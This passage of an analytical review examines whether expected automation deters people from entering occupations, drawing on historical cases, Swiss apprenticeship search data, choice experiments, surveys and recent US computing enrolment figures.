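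The study has no data on what workers believed. Frey and Osborne's estimates are academic forecasts, which few cashiers or clerks probably read. Workers may have reached similar conclusions by watching their own workplaces, but they may also have avoided these jobs for reasons unrelated to computers. The estimates tend to be highest for low-paid work, and low wages in the United States rose quickly in the late 2010s, when many states increased their minimum wage. Those wage increases could explain part of the pay effect in the years when it is largest.

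### Truck drivers and the self-driving truck

Truck drivers, who succeeded the teamsters, now face a threat too, and the evidence on age is mixed. Cavounidis and colleagues measured how men's moves into and out of truck driving changed between 2005–2006 and 2015–2018, and compared this with the change in six less threatened occupations. Relative to those occupations, entry into trucking fell sharply among men aged 30 to 45 and rose among older men, except those close to retirement. Drivers aged 46 to 56 also became more likely to stay.

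Men under 30 entered trucking at nearly the same relative rate as before. The theory doesn't easily explain this, because they have the most working years at risk. The choice of comparison jobs may also affect the result, since five of the six are managerial or supervisory jobs, which people often reach in mid-career. If more men in their thirties were being promoted to these jobs, entry into trucking would look weak by comparison even if nobody feared automation.

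Evidence on pay and numbers is even weaker. A chart in the NBER digest shows that truckers' employment fell by roughly a tenth between 2006 and 2022, relative to the occupations they most often move to or from, while their relative pay rose by about 7%. But Cavounidis and colleagues left these trends out of the later version of their paper because they thought readers might overestimate the strength of the evidence. The result depends on the data source, the comparison group and who counts as a trucker. Cavounidis and colleagues also mention a survey in which drivers seemed to think self-driving trucks were too far off to matter to any but the youngest drivers. The sample may be biased, since people who expect self-driving trucks soon are less likely to become drivers.

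### Computer science after the dot-com crash

Teamsters needed little formal training, so American computer science in the 2000s is a closer parallel to the choices students face today. It involved a degree, the job market had collapsed, and many people believed the work would soon go elsewhere. They mostly expected offshoring, the transfer of programming to countries with lower wages. For an American student deciding whether to learn to program, offshoring was much the same kind of threat as automation.

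The number of new computer science majors at US departments that award doctorates fell from 15,958 in autumn 2000 to 7,915 in autumn 2007, according to the Computing Research Association's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008). Total enrolment in these departments fell by 49% from its peak in 2001–02, and the number of bachelor's degrees fell by 43% in three years, to 8,021. The share of new students at all American colleges who planned to major in computer science fell by 70% between 2000 and 2005.

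Recovery took much longer. The number of new computer science majors fell to a low of 7,798 in autumn 2006, according to an earlier CRA report. The National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018) gives the average number of majors per department as 398 in 2001 and 192 in 2006. The average did not clearly pass its old peak until 2013, and by 2015 it had reached 721.

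Current jobs (N) and expectations (F) in the earlier equation both worsened after 2000. In Stanford's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?*, the computer scientist Eric Roberts argues that they recovered at different times. By 2004 the industry was hiring at its pre-crash rate, but student numbers did not rise substantially until after 2007. Roberts attributes the delay partly to memories of the crash and partly to a belief that programming jobs would soon disappear through automation or offshoring. A 2006 report by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, found more information-technology jobs in the United States than at the height of the boom.

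If Roberts is right, this is one of the clearest recorded cases of people avoiding a skill because they expected demand for it to fall, and their fear was wrong. But Roberts was arguing publicly at the time that programming had a good future, and offers little direct evidence of what students thought. It is also unclear how quickly jobs came back. Roberts describes a small dip between 2000 and 2002. *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments* (Weinstein, 2017) found that employment in computer industries fell by 15%, and did not fall steeply until 2003. Roberts and Weinstein may be counting different jobs, since many programmers work for banks, hospitals and other firms outside the computer industry. On Weinstein's figures, students who avoided the subject in 2004 or 2005 could have been reacting to a real and recent slump.

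The timing of the first drop also does not show whether worries about offshoring caused it. Schoenberger reported in the Mercury News that undergraduate enrolment kept growing after the crash, then fell by 19% in a year amid those worries. But students who had already committed to the subject when the crash came mostly finished their degrees, as Weinstein also found, so total enrolment would have lagged behind the job market anyway.

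There is little direct evidence about students' fear of outsourcing. *Outsourcing and the Decrease of IS Program Enrollment* describes interviews with eight information systems students at Ohio University. All eight took a negative view of outsourcing and their job prospects, and they named parents, the news and friends as their main sources. They had all chosen the subject despite their worries, so the interviews show where the fear came from but not how many people it kept away.

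Weinstein's study helps identify the cause by comparing universities according to the share of local workers who were in computer industries in 2000. If students were reacting to the loss of jobs, interest should have fallen most at universities near the firms that collapsed, whereas fear spread by national news should have reduced it more evenly. Where the local share was ten percentage points higher, the share of degrees in computer science fell by an additional 1.1 percentage points between 2002 and 2008, or about 41%.

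Weinstein tested whether students near Silicon Valley responded more strongly because they had heard more about the crash. The test used students who had gone to university at least 350 miles from home, in places with little computer industry. Weinstein matched those from around San Jose or Austin, the two cities most dependent on computing, with classmates from elsewhere who had similar grades and family backgrounds. Both groups responded to the boom and bust in much the same way, so a lack of information probably does not explain the weaker response in places far from the industry. Students who had stayed closer to home seemed to respond less than the San Jose students did, though many of these differences were not statistically significant. Weinstein interprets the results to mean that students care most about jobs in places where they are willing to live.

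This is evidence that the job market at the time mattered a good deal, but it doesn't rule out fear as another cause. In the version published five years later, Weinstein (2022) calculated that the extra response at the most exposed universities accounts for 15–45% of the national change in degrees, across four shocks that include the dot-com crash. More than half of the change was therefore common to the whole country. Fear of offshoring could have caused part of that common fall, but so could the national job market, and comparing places cannot separate the two.

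### From teamsters to expert overseers

Together, these cases support the claim that people avoid skills they expect to lose value. The teamsters are the best evidence, because the entry of older men is hard to explain any other way. The size of the response is harder to apply to jobs like radiology. Young men's entry fell by a third in a decade when the threat became steadily more credible, but a teamster, unlike a radiologist, could learn the job quickly and leave it without losing much.

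Young teamsters could also move into related work. Among teamsters who left for another occupation in the 1920s, about 13% of those aged 26 to 35 became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5% of those aged 56 to 65. Knowing the city streets and how to load a wagon was still useful to a truck driver. Young radiologists might similarly move into work on AI systems. If they did, a fall in the number of radiologists would overstate the loss of people who can read a scan.

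The teamsters are a poor guide to the second claim, that fewer entrants mean fewer or worse experts, because late entrants made up for some of the missing young workers. A profession with long training cannot count on late entrants. If fewer young people joined, it would keep its experience for some years and then lose much of it quickly as its older members retired.

A field can lose half its intake and later attract more students than ever, as computer science did, but this can take twelve years. Later enrolment does not enlarge the small classes of the mid-2000s, and later graduates have less experience. A graduate of 2007 would have nearly twenty years' experience in 2026, and a graduate of 2015 about eleven. People with other degrees or from abroad may have filled part of the gap, which enrolment records would not show. Expansion also requires teachers. During the boom of the late 1990s,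 departments filled only about half of their open tenure-track posts in one year, according to a review that Stanford cites, partly because industry was hiring potential teachers.

None of these cases provides evidence on whether overseeing AI takes experts, or on whether anything could replace them in time. Nobody needed former teamsters to check deliveries made by truck, because a merchant could see whether the goods had arrived. The skill of driving horses could therefore disappear without making trucks less reliable. But a patient cannot see whether software has missed a tumour, so checking may require someone who can read the scan.

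## How young people react to AI in surveys, experiments and job searches

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 gave researchers an exact date when expectations about automation changed, unlike the histories of teamsters and programmers. Employers did not have time to replace anyone with it in the first few weeks, so any young people who looked for different jobs that soon were probably reacting to what they expected, not to jobs already lost. The clearest record of such a reaction comes from Switzerland, where about two-thirds of young people choose an occupation at around age fifteen.

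### Apprenticeship searches before and after ChatGPT

A Swiss apprentice spends three or four years learning one of about 240 occupations. Firms begin signing contracts in October or November for places that start the following summer, and signing peaks in spring, so ChatGPT's release in November 2022 came while a year group was deciding. In *This Time It's Different*, Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023) used log files from the national website where most training firms advertise. Their 4.6 million records count the daily searches for each occupation in each canton from January 2021 to June 2023. People use this site to find firms they can apply to, so a search there shows more commitment than reading about a career.

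Searches fell by about 8% after the launch, and by much more for some occupations than for others. The table gives the paper's estimates as percentages, which slightly overstates the largest falls.

| Occupations | Change in searches |
|---|---|
| All | −7.9% |
| Mainly manual | −5.4% |
| Mainly cognitive | −14.2% |
| Routine manual | −3.0% |
| Routine cognitive | −18.4% |
| Non-routine cognitive | −11.8% |
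| Lowest demands on the local language | −5.3% |
| Highest demands on the local language | −15.1% |

Mathematics showed the opposite pattern to language. Searches fell by about 6% for the occupations that demand the most mathematics and by about 13% for those that demand the least. It was reasonable to guess in 2022 that mathematical work was safer from AI, which was then better with words than with numbers.

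Goller and colleagues compared searches on days before and after the launch. They adjusted for the season, the day of the week, the size of each year group and the usual popularity of each occupation, and attributed the remaining difference to ChatGPT. They also ran a placebo test that set the launch date in one of the preceding weeks, and found no effect. After the real launch, the fall appeared immediately and grew over the first weeks. The number of vacancies did not change significantly, so a shortage of places does not explain the fall. In the equation for ΔE, expectations (F) had changed while current openings (N) had not.

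The main weakness is that the news reached everyone at once, so no untreated group shows what would have happened without ChatGPT. Searches for manual occupations fell too, perhaps because teenagers were unsure which skills AI would affect, so those occupations can't fill that role. Anything else that reduced searches that winter would therefore look like an effect of ChatGPT. The overall figure may also depend heavily on a single month. If the adjustment for years follows calendar years, it absorbs the whole change in 2023, because every day of that year came after the launch. The estimate would then come from comparing December 2022 with the rest of 2022 and with December 2021.

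The gap between cognitive and manual occupations is more convincing than the overall fall, because a general change in habits, such as a move to private job sites, would probably have affected both kinds of occupation. One rival explanation applies specifically to office work. Swissinfo's *Swiss youth in vocational training seek jobs less prone to automation* mentions a 2023 reform of commercial training that added digital content and a requirement to learn two foreign languages. Teenagers searching that winter would have started their training in the year of the reform, and it may have put off those who were weak at languages. But people usually know about a new curriculum well in advance, so the reform doesn't easily explain a fall that began at the end of November.

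The teenagers' searches also did not follow older expert forecasts. Searches fell by about 11% for occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated at low risk of automation, but by only 7% for those rated at high risk. Goller and colleagues suggest that young people may have already taken the older risks into account, or may have thought the new technology threatened different jobs. Either way, Frey and Osborne's ratings are a poor measure of what frightened young people after 2022, even if they were a fair measure for the American occupations that Cavounidis and colleagues studied up to 2019.

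### Fewer searches but as many apprentices

The version published in *Labour Economics* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2025) adds a stronger method called difference-in-discontinuity. This method measures the jump at the date of an event and subtracts the jump at a comparable date without one, such as the same day a year earlier, to cancel out seasonal changes. The decline in searches remained. It also matched newer ratings of which occupations AI could affect, although those ratings came out after the teenagers' searches.

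The published version also covers later hiring, which matters more for the supply of experts. The number of signed apprenticeship contracts did not fall, but Goller and colleagues found signs that the quality of applicants declined, especially for the commercial employee apprenticeship, the most widely offered in the country. Firms seem to have filled their places with people they would previously have turned down.

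This is a little surprising, because Goller and Wolter (2021) found that searches on the same website and contracts followed the same pattern over time during the pandemic. Perhaps lockdowns held back both firms and applicants, whereas after ChatGPT firms still wanted apprentices. If so, contracts held up because employers did not share the teenagers' fears, and they might fall if employers also began to cut training places.

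The Swiss study therefore supports the claim that people avoid skills they expect machines to take over. It gives less support to the claim that this reduces the supply of experts, and its evidence for that concerns the quality of applicants rather than their number. Weaker applicants at fifteen can still become good employees by twenty-five, and nobody has yet followed these apprentices for that long.

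Some people in Switzerland doubt that AI has made commercial apprenticeships less popular. In a 2024 national survey of young people, the popularity of these apprenticeships dropped significantly for the first time in six years, but the political scientist Martina Mousson, whose institute ran the survey, told Swissinfo that linking this to AI was "still speculative". The association of commercial employees also saw too little evidence of a link. In the same survey, only a quarter of respondents thought AI would reduce their chances in the job market, though more than 40% worried that digitalisation might make their skills irrelevant. The answers about job chances alone would have suggested little change in behaviour.

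### Fear of replacement and dislike of working with AI

A teenager may avoid office work because they expect the job to disappear, or because they expect it to survive but don't want to spend the day with a chatbot. Search records don't show which motive applies. Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) separated the two with a discrete-choice experiment in *Generative AI and Career Choices*.

They put it into an official Swiss survey of school-leavers in early 2025. It reached a nationally representative sample of 7,285 people aged about fifteen, with a response rate of 68%. Each person chose three times between two training programmes that led to different occupations. The occupations varied in four ways:

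- monthly pay of 6,500, 7,000 or 7,500 Swiss francs (CHF)
- a 10%, 30% or 50% risk that technology would completely replace the occupation within five years
- AI help with 10%, 40% or 70% of daily tasks
- whether or not employers encouraged continuing education

Because these features varied independently, an occupation could involve a lot of AI and still be safe. The researchers then calculated how much extra pay would make up for each unwelcome feature. A negative figure in the table means the teenagers would give up pay to have the feature.

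| Feature | All | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points more automation risk | CHF 853 | CHF 920 | CHF 790 |
| 20 points more AI use | CHF 113 | CHF 187 | CHF 49 |
| Continuing education | −CHF 639 | −CHF 606 | −CHF 673 |

The teenagers wanted extra pay equal to about 12% of the CHF 7,000 median to accept the extra risk, and less than 2% to accept the extra AI use. Their small dislike of AI seems to come largely from its association with risk. When the analysis let risk and AI use interact, the teenagers would give up CHF 101 a month for 20 points more AI use, as long as the risk stayed the same and neither job offered continuing education. With continuing education, they would give up CHF 157. But if risk rose together with AI use, they wanted CHF 117 for the extra AI, in addition to compensation for the risk itself.

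Young people hardly mind AI use but mind automation risk a great deal, and the exposure scores that some studies use to sort occupations or degrees do not separate the two. Students may therefore be avoiding automation risk even if enrolment holds up in highly exposed subjects, because they may expect AI to assist people in some of those subjects and replace them in others.

The teenagers also cared how much of a job involved AI. When AI was used for between 10% and 40% of tasks, they valued an increase of 20 percentage points at CHF 215 a month. Between 40% and 70%, they wanted CHF 462 more a month to accept the same increase. At that rate, they would want nearly CHF 700 a month, about a tenth of median pay, to go from 40% to 70%, even without any extra risk. A radiologist or translator who mostly checks AI output would have a job with this much AI use. The experiment asked about working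 with AI's help, not about checking its output, but it suggests that a profession of overseers could struggle to attract young people even if everyone believed the work was safe. Those who most wanted to work with their hands disliked AI use about four times as much as the others.

### How much weight the amounts can bear

The CHF 853 is plausible as a response to expected losses. If people who lost their occupation also lost 61% of their pay for good, a 20-percentage-point higher chance of losing it would reduce their expected pay by about 12%. This calculation leaves out when the loss comes and any pay premium lost with the job. A 61% loss would be severe, but not implausible for someone who has to start again in a different trade.

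The amount adults asked for is harder to explain. *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?* (Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 5,952 Swiss residents aged 25 to 60, run in autumn 2023. People would accept a salary almost 20% lower to reduce their automation risk by 10 points. Gschwendt and colleagues, citing the later published version, give the adults' figure as 34% of the median wage for 20 points, nearly three times what the teenagers wanted. On the same rough calculation, even people who expected to lose all their pay for ever if their job were automated would ask for only 20%. The adults must have strongly disliked the uncertainty itself, cared a lot about something other than pay, or exaggerated because no real money was involved.

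The adults also answered a different question. Cattaneo and colleagues asked each of them to choose a career for an imaginary forty-year-old son or daughter, an age chosen because people cannot easily retrain or retire early at forty. The risk covered ten years instead of five, and the careers also differed in education and seniority. Teenagers have less training to lose, so a smaller figure makes sense, and younger people in the adult sample also asked for less. The gap between the two experiments therefore does not show that teenagers are unconcerned.

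Both experiments rely on hypothetical choices. Cattaneo and colleagues defend this method by citing research in which call-centre applicants' stated preferences closely matched their choices between real jobs, and a study in which stated preferences about education and work correlated strongly with what people later did. This evidence may not apply to automation risk, because most people know what an evening shift or a lower salary is like, but hardly anyone has seen an occupation vanish within five years. The teenagers also never saw a pay difference of more than CHF 1,000, while a move from 10% to 50% risk would require about CHF 1,700 at the estimated rate, so the estimate is more reliable for small differences in risk than for large ones.

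More fundamentally, the experiments tell participants what the risk is, so they estimate how strongly people react to a given change in expectations (b in the equation for ΔE), but not how far expectations have changed. A rough calculation connects them to the search data. If a teenager comes to believe that an occupation is 10 points riskier, the experimental estimates equate this to a pay cut of about 6%. With the elasticities of 2 to 3 that Freeman reported for entry to professions, 12–18% fewer people would want to enter, before any rise in pay. Searches for cognitive occupations fell by 14%. Freeman's figures come from a different country and from graduate jobs, so the match may be a coincidence, but a modest change in beliefs would be enough to produce a response of that size.

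### Mathematicians who think of leaving

The Swiss teenagers of 2022 treated mathematical occupations as fairly safe, but by autumn 2026 many young mathematicians no longer felt safe. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports 268 anonymous survey responses from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions in at least five countries. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, Romero (2026) describes this result as "what a dying field looks like".

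The survey cannot support such a strong conclusion, mainly because of how it found its respondents. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the three researchers, all graduate students at MIT, first planned a small questionnaire for their own department as the basis for a letter about the problems AI was causing. The questionnaire then spread from one university to the next. Brandenberger and colleagues say they aimed to give early-career researchers a platform for their opinions and concerns. People with strong concerns are more likely to fill in such a questionnaire and pass it on. The answers average fewer than five per institution, and nobody knows how many people saw the questionnaire and ignored it. The 70% figure also does not distinguish a fall from 80% to 75% from a fall from 80% to 10%.

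The survey's timing could bias the result in either direction. Nearly everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. DeepTech describes that proof as about 17 million lines of code, which a computer has checked but people have not yet understood. A survey in December might find more people planning to leave. But the question covered only the last couple of months, in a year of constant news about AI, so the answers may reflect alarm that fades before anyone has to apply for a job.

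Some of these mathematicians may also be reacting to how AI has already changed their work. DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used AI in their research said they disliked using it, and that about 17% of all respondents were paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. Fear of falling behind in the race to publish seems to have driven much of this spending. So a mathematician might leave because they expect jobs to disappear, or because the remaining jobs involve less of the thinking that attracted them to mathematics. The Swiss teenagers' dislike of heavy AI use suggests that the second reason could matter even if no jobs are lost.

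If these researchers leave, mathematics will lose people who already have most of their training and who would have taught the next students. That loss would come much sooner than one caused by today's school-leavers choosing other careers. The survey is a useful warning, but it measures how a self-selected group felt at one moment, not how many will leave.

### Students who say AI changed their minds

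Among people who have invested less, the reported effect can be much smaller. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?*, Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues (2025) asked Dutch high-school students whether the rise of AI had affected their decision about studying computing. Of the 80 who answered, 79% reported no influence, 11% a positive one and 10% a negative one. In the same group, 22 students had given up the idea of studying computing, but only about eight reported a negative influence from AI, so most of the 22 must have had other reasons.

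This group of high-school students was small and unusually keen. All of them were already taking informatics as an optional subject, so the survey missed anyone who had already turned away because of AI, as did the survey of computer science students' job anxiety. They also answered in 2025, before much of AI's recent progress. In the same study, about 59% of university computing students were worried about AI, compared with 36% of the high-school students. People seem to worry more once they have committed to a field.

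American polls give much higher figures. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, cite a poll by the Lumina Foundation and Gallup. In it, 42% of bachelor's students said AI had made them reconsider their choice of degree, and 16% said it had already made them change their field of study. If most of the students who changed had left subjects that AI might affect, enrolment in those subjects would have collapsed.

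Eckhardt and Goldschlag grouped degrees by the AI exposure of the jobs their graduates usually take, and found that undergraduate enrolment in the most exposed group was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Computer science enrolment fell by 8% in 2025, but growth in other exposed subjects, such as engineering, more than made up for it. The poll in which students named AI as a reason for changing subject did not ask which subjects they had moved between. Some may have switched *towards* subjects where they would learn to use AI, and others may have moved between two exposed subjects, such as from computing to engineering. Many American students also change subject for ordinary reasons, and some of them may have named AI because the question mentioned it.

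Eckhardt and Goldschlag go too far when they write that students are "flocking" to exposed degrees. Their growth figures cover the eight years since 2017, most of them before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how students responded to it. In their own comparison of 2024 with 2025, more exposed subjects tended to grow less, and the relationship narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Exposed degrees also lead to the highest pay, which would attract students even if AI worried them. The figures rule out a mass movement away from exposed degrees in general, but not a smaller one away from the subjects students consider most at risk.

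### From intention to action

Stated intentions can overstate what people will do, because it is easy to report a change of mind in a survey. The American poll probably has this weakness, and perhaps the mathematicians' survey does too, as do surveys of medical students about radiology. But surveys can also understate changes in behavior. Most Swiss teenagers did not expect AI to reduce their chances, yet searches for office work had already fallen sharply. Teenagers can stop looking at one kind of vacancy without deciding to avoid AI or feeling that they are worried about it.

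Searches are closer to action than opinions, and for most purposes they are better evidence, but they show only what applicants wanted. The steady number of Swiss contracts shows how much can change between wanting a place and filling one. Estimates of the future number of experts should therefore start from enrolments, contracts and completed training, and use surveys mainly to explain why those figures changed.

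People also respond to the threat of automation by learning more. In a survey experiment by Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, information about how easily machines could do people's jobs made them more willing to take further training. In highly automatable occupations, willingness rose by five percentage points. Cattaneo and colleagues also cite research by Di Giacomo and Lerch, which found that more young people went to college in response to industrial robots. The effect on the supply of overseers depends on what people choose to learn. A translator who studies patent law may become better at judging machine translations of patents, but the profession loses that ability if the translator retrains as a nurse.

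## Programming: enrolment records since 2024

The National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit, collects records from colleges that account for about 97% of enrolment at American degree-granting institutions. After a decade of rapid growth, its count of students in computer and information sciences fell in autumn 2025 and has kept falling. The counts do not show the reasons for students' choices.

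### Three figures for one year

The press has reported falls in enrolment of 8.1%, 8.4% and 3.6% for roughly the same period. All three figures are correct, but they come from different terms and different kinds of college. The differences are clear from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026); the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) and *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026), for the year to spring 2026; and *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), for the latest term. Each figure in the table compares a term with the same term a year earlier, and a dash marks a figure missing from these publications.

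| Computing students | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, four-year colleges | −8.1% | −8.4% | −12.4% |
| Undergraduates, colleges awarding mainly associate degrees and some bachelor's degrees | −3.6% | −9.3% | – |
| Undergraduates, two-year colleges | – | −11.2% | −12.3% |
| Graduate students | −14.0% | – | −10.4% |

The decline in enrolment at four-year colleges hardly changed between autumn and spring. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Computer science enrollment is plunging*, makes it seem to have more than doubled within months by putting the 8.4% for four-year colleges next to the 3.6%. Most students enrolled in autumn are still enrolled in spring, so the two declines are largely the same loss and should not be added together.

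The figure for autumn 2026 shows a faster decline. According to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*, four-year colleges had about 659,700 computing undergraduates in autumn 2024 and about 606,000 a year later. A further 12.4% fall would leave about 531,000, a fifth fewer than in 2024. Total college enrolment was flat in autumn 2026, and health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%, so a general shortage of students does not explain the loss.

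Preliminary figures can change. University Business' *Community colleges, certificates shine as fall enrollment hits 3-year stride* reported a preliminary 7.7% decline in computing enrolment at four-year colleges in 2025, and the final figure was 8.1%. The estimate of total enrolment growth changed more, from 2.0% in the National Student Clearinghouse's *Preliminary Fall Report Shows Steady Undergraduate Enrollment Growth* (2025) to 1.0% in the final report. An error of about one percentage point would still leave a double-digit decline in computing.

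Total enrolment also depends on how many people graduate. The survey by the Computing Research Association (CRA) tracks 83 university departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025. In 2025 they had 20,664 new computer science majors, 12.9% fewer than in 2024, while their total enrolment in the subject fell by only 4.1%. They also awarded a record 32,266 degrees, about 3,700 more than in 2024, while the number of new majors fell by about 3,000. The graduation of the boom's large classes therefore contributed at least as much as weaker recruitment to turning growth into decline. The number of new majors is the better sign of what students now want, because total enrolment would keep falling for a few years even if recruitment stopped getting worse.

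### California, graduate schools and China

TechSpot reports that the University of California had 12,652 computer science undergraduates in 2025, 6% fewer than in 2024 and 9% fewer than in 2023. Only the San Diego campus avoided the decline. According to Government Technology's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*, it was also the only campus to have launched an AI major.

Much of the decline may have come from Berkeley, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes figures from the Daily Californian showing that Berkeley had 1,029 computer science graduates in 2024–25, with 851 expected in 2025–26 and about 350 in 2027. On those forecasts, Berkeley's third- and fourth-year classes together had about 680 fewer students in autumn 2025 than a year earlier, while the whole university system lost about 800.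 California Magazine attributes Berkeley's dip to a "supply-side constraint", meaning that the university limited places. Most of the class of 2027 would also have applied in autumn 2022, when ChatGPT was just appearing. This estimate of Berkeley's share is rough because it leaves out younger students and growth at San Diego, but the Californian total is still a poor measure of how students feel about AI.

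Visa policy is a stronger explanation for graduate students than for undergraduates. Michigan Public (2026) links the drop in graduate enrolment, which was mostly in master's programmes, to cancelled research funding and federal policies that limited or disrupted student visas. In autumn 2025 the Clearinghouse counted about 10,000 fewer international graduate students across all subjects, while computing alone lost about 31,000 graduate students. Even if the whole international decline had been in computing, it would explain only about a third of that loss. The true share could be higher, because growth in other subjects may hide a larger decline in computing and the Clearinghouse may not know every student's visa status. New limits on federal graduate loans were a further deterrent in autumn 2026, according to The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide,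 Clearinghouse Finds* (2026).

Visas can explain only a little of the fall in undergraduate enrolment. International students made up 13% of computer science enrolment in CRA's departments, so more than half of them would have had to leave to produce an 8% fall. The number of international undergraduates in all subjects rose by 3.2% that autumn.

Chinese universities are expanding the teaching of AI. TechCrunch's *The great computer science exodus (and where students are going instead)* reports that Zhejiang University has made AI coursework compulsory and that Tsinghua University has created new interdisciplinary AI colleges. Nearly 60% of Chinese students and academic staff use AI tools several times a day. None of this establishes whether more or fewer Chinese students are choosing computing. But a country can respond to AI by requiring more people to study it, and American enrolment is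 a poor guide to the world's supply of programmers.

### A weak job market and the end of a boom

American computing was due for a slowdown even without automation. Annual bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from about 56,000 in 2014 to 122,000 in 2024, according to National Science Foundation figures cited by The Next Web. Ryoo and Rosen's work on engineers suggests that students can foresee a crowded market and avoid it, so some of today's students may be avoiding computing for that reason rather than because they expect automation. Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science* describes a 15-year boom that may be ending, and reports that the fall in autumn 2025 was the largest one-year fall for any major since at least 2020. A crowded market could start such a decline, but it does not easily explain why the decline was so abrupt.

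The market for new programmers had also weakened. *The computer science major is dying* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reports that job postings for software developers dropped as enrolment fell. Matthew Holsapple, the Clearinghouse's senior director of research, told Michigan Public that the rise of AI was also influencing the shift away from computer science. The Clearinghouse does not ask students for their reasons, so this is his informed opinion.

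Data on graduates' jobs looked better than these accounts imply, at least until 2024. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that the overwhelming majority of young computer science graduates still worked in computing and mathematical occupations in 2023 and 2024, a share less than one percentage point below its average before the pandemic. But their figures describe the kind of work graduates do, not how many are unemployed, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag suggest that some graduates might stay unemployed while they wait for a job in their field. The data also end before the record class of 2025 looked for work, so they would not show any later rise in unemployment among computing graduates.

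Some of the weakness in hiring also probably predates generative AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, a study of LinkedIn profiles by Morgan Frank and colleagues. The study found that, after ChatGPT's launch, graduates whose courses had exposed them most to AI earned more and found jobs faster. A student who avoided computing because older friends could not find work may have been reacting to high interest rates or earlier overhiring as much as to AI.

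Visa rules and limits on university places hardly affect which courses pupils take at school, so school enrolment can help test some of these explanations. The number of pupils taking AP Computer Science A, a programming course with a national exam, grew from 15,660 in 2002 to 98,136 in 2024 and then fell two years running, according to the newsletter Tech Unpacked. Over the same two years, the numbers taking AP biology, chemistry and introductory physics each grew by double-digit percentages. AP Computer Science A also declined more sharply than a more conceptual computing course. So demand for programming itself has fallen among sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, who would not look for a graduate job until about 2030. Today's vacancies should matter less to them than to students about to graduate, though they may well judge the future by what they hear about those vacancies.

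### What Light found, and did not find

The most careful study of how students have responded to AI exposure is *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), by Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Light used catalogues and timetables from 1,019 American colleges, which give the number of students in each class. He extracted verb-object pairs, such as "analyze data" or "write essays", from the course descriptions and scored each field by how much these tasks overlap with what large language models can do. He then compared fields within the same college before and after ChatGPT's release, adjusting for changes that affected the whole college.

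Before the release, enrolment in more and less exposed fields followed similar trends. Afterwards, enrolment in the more exposed fields fell relative to the less exposed ones. By 2025–26, enrolment in a field one standard deviation more exposed (roughly the gap between sociology and computer science) was about 1.5% lower than it would otherwise have been. The effect is statistically significant and still growing, but small.

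It is far too small to explain the fall in computer science enrolment. The Next Web reports that enrolment in computer science classes fell by about 4.6% in a single year at the average college in Light's data, and that the subject's share of all enrolment fell for the first time in twenty years. Students do not seem to be simply avoiding whatever AI can do. Statistics and data science are beside computer science at the top of Light's ranking, yet the Clearinghouse reports rapid growth in data science and data analytics, to nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025. The cause must be more specific to programming, perhaps the market for junior programmers or a belief that AI threatens coding in particular.

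Light does not claim that AI caused the decline. According to The Next Web, Light gives five possible causes: the weaker market for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, poorer preparation in mathematics, demographic changes linked to immigration, and the rise of data science. The data cannot separate these causes, nor can they separate two opposite effects of AI on the choice of course. AI may deter students by making a skill seem less valuable, but it might also attract some by making the homework easier. The small negative effect that Light measured is the net of the two, so the fear of lower returns could have a stronger effect than that figure suggests.

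### Why two analyses of AI exposure disagree

Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that the most exposed degrees have grown since 2017, which is the strongest evidence against a general retreat from exposed subjects. Goldman Sachs's analysis suggests there has been one, and Lichtenberg describes its result as statistically significant. Both analyses show that computer science shrank in 2025. Their results differ mostly because they measure exposure differently and compare different years.

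| | Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Goldman Sachs | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Tasks that AI could do or help with in graduates' usual jobs | Risk that AI will automate graduates' usual jobs | Overlap between course content and what language models can do |
| Subjects | 39 groups of degrees | More than 180 majors | 52 fields |
| Main comparison | 2017 with 2025 | Changes up to 2025–26 | 2022–23 with 2025–26 |
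| Result | Most exposed fifth up 8% | Computing down over 10%; health and engineering up about 3% on average | 1.5% lower enrolment per standard deviation of exposure |

Engineering accounts for much of the difference. Eckhardt and Goldschlag class it as highly exposed because AI can do or help with many of an engineer's tasks. In Lichtenberg's account of the Goldman analysis, it is one of the safer subjects students are moving into. Students who choose engineering therefore count as evidence for both conclusions. Judging by the Swiss teenagers' answers, a score that tries to isolate the risk of replacement is probably closer to what drives students' choices.

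The base year matters just as much. About 446,000 students were taking computing at four-year colleges in spring 2019, judging by the growth figures in Campus Technology's *Enrollment in Computer and Information Sciences Up Despite Overall Decline* (2019). Computing enrolment was still more than a third higher than that in autumn 2025, just after its sharp one-year fall. A comparison with 2017 covers several years of boom and only one of decline, so it mostly reflects the boom.

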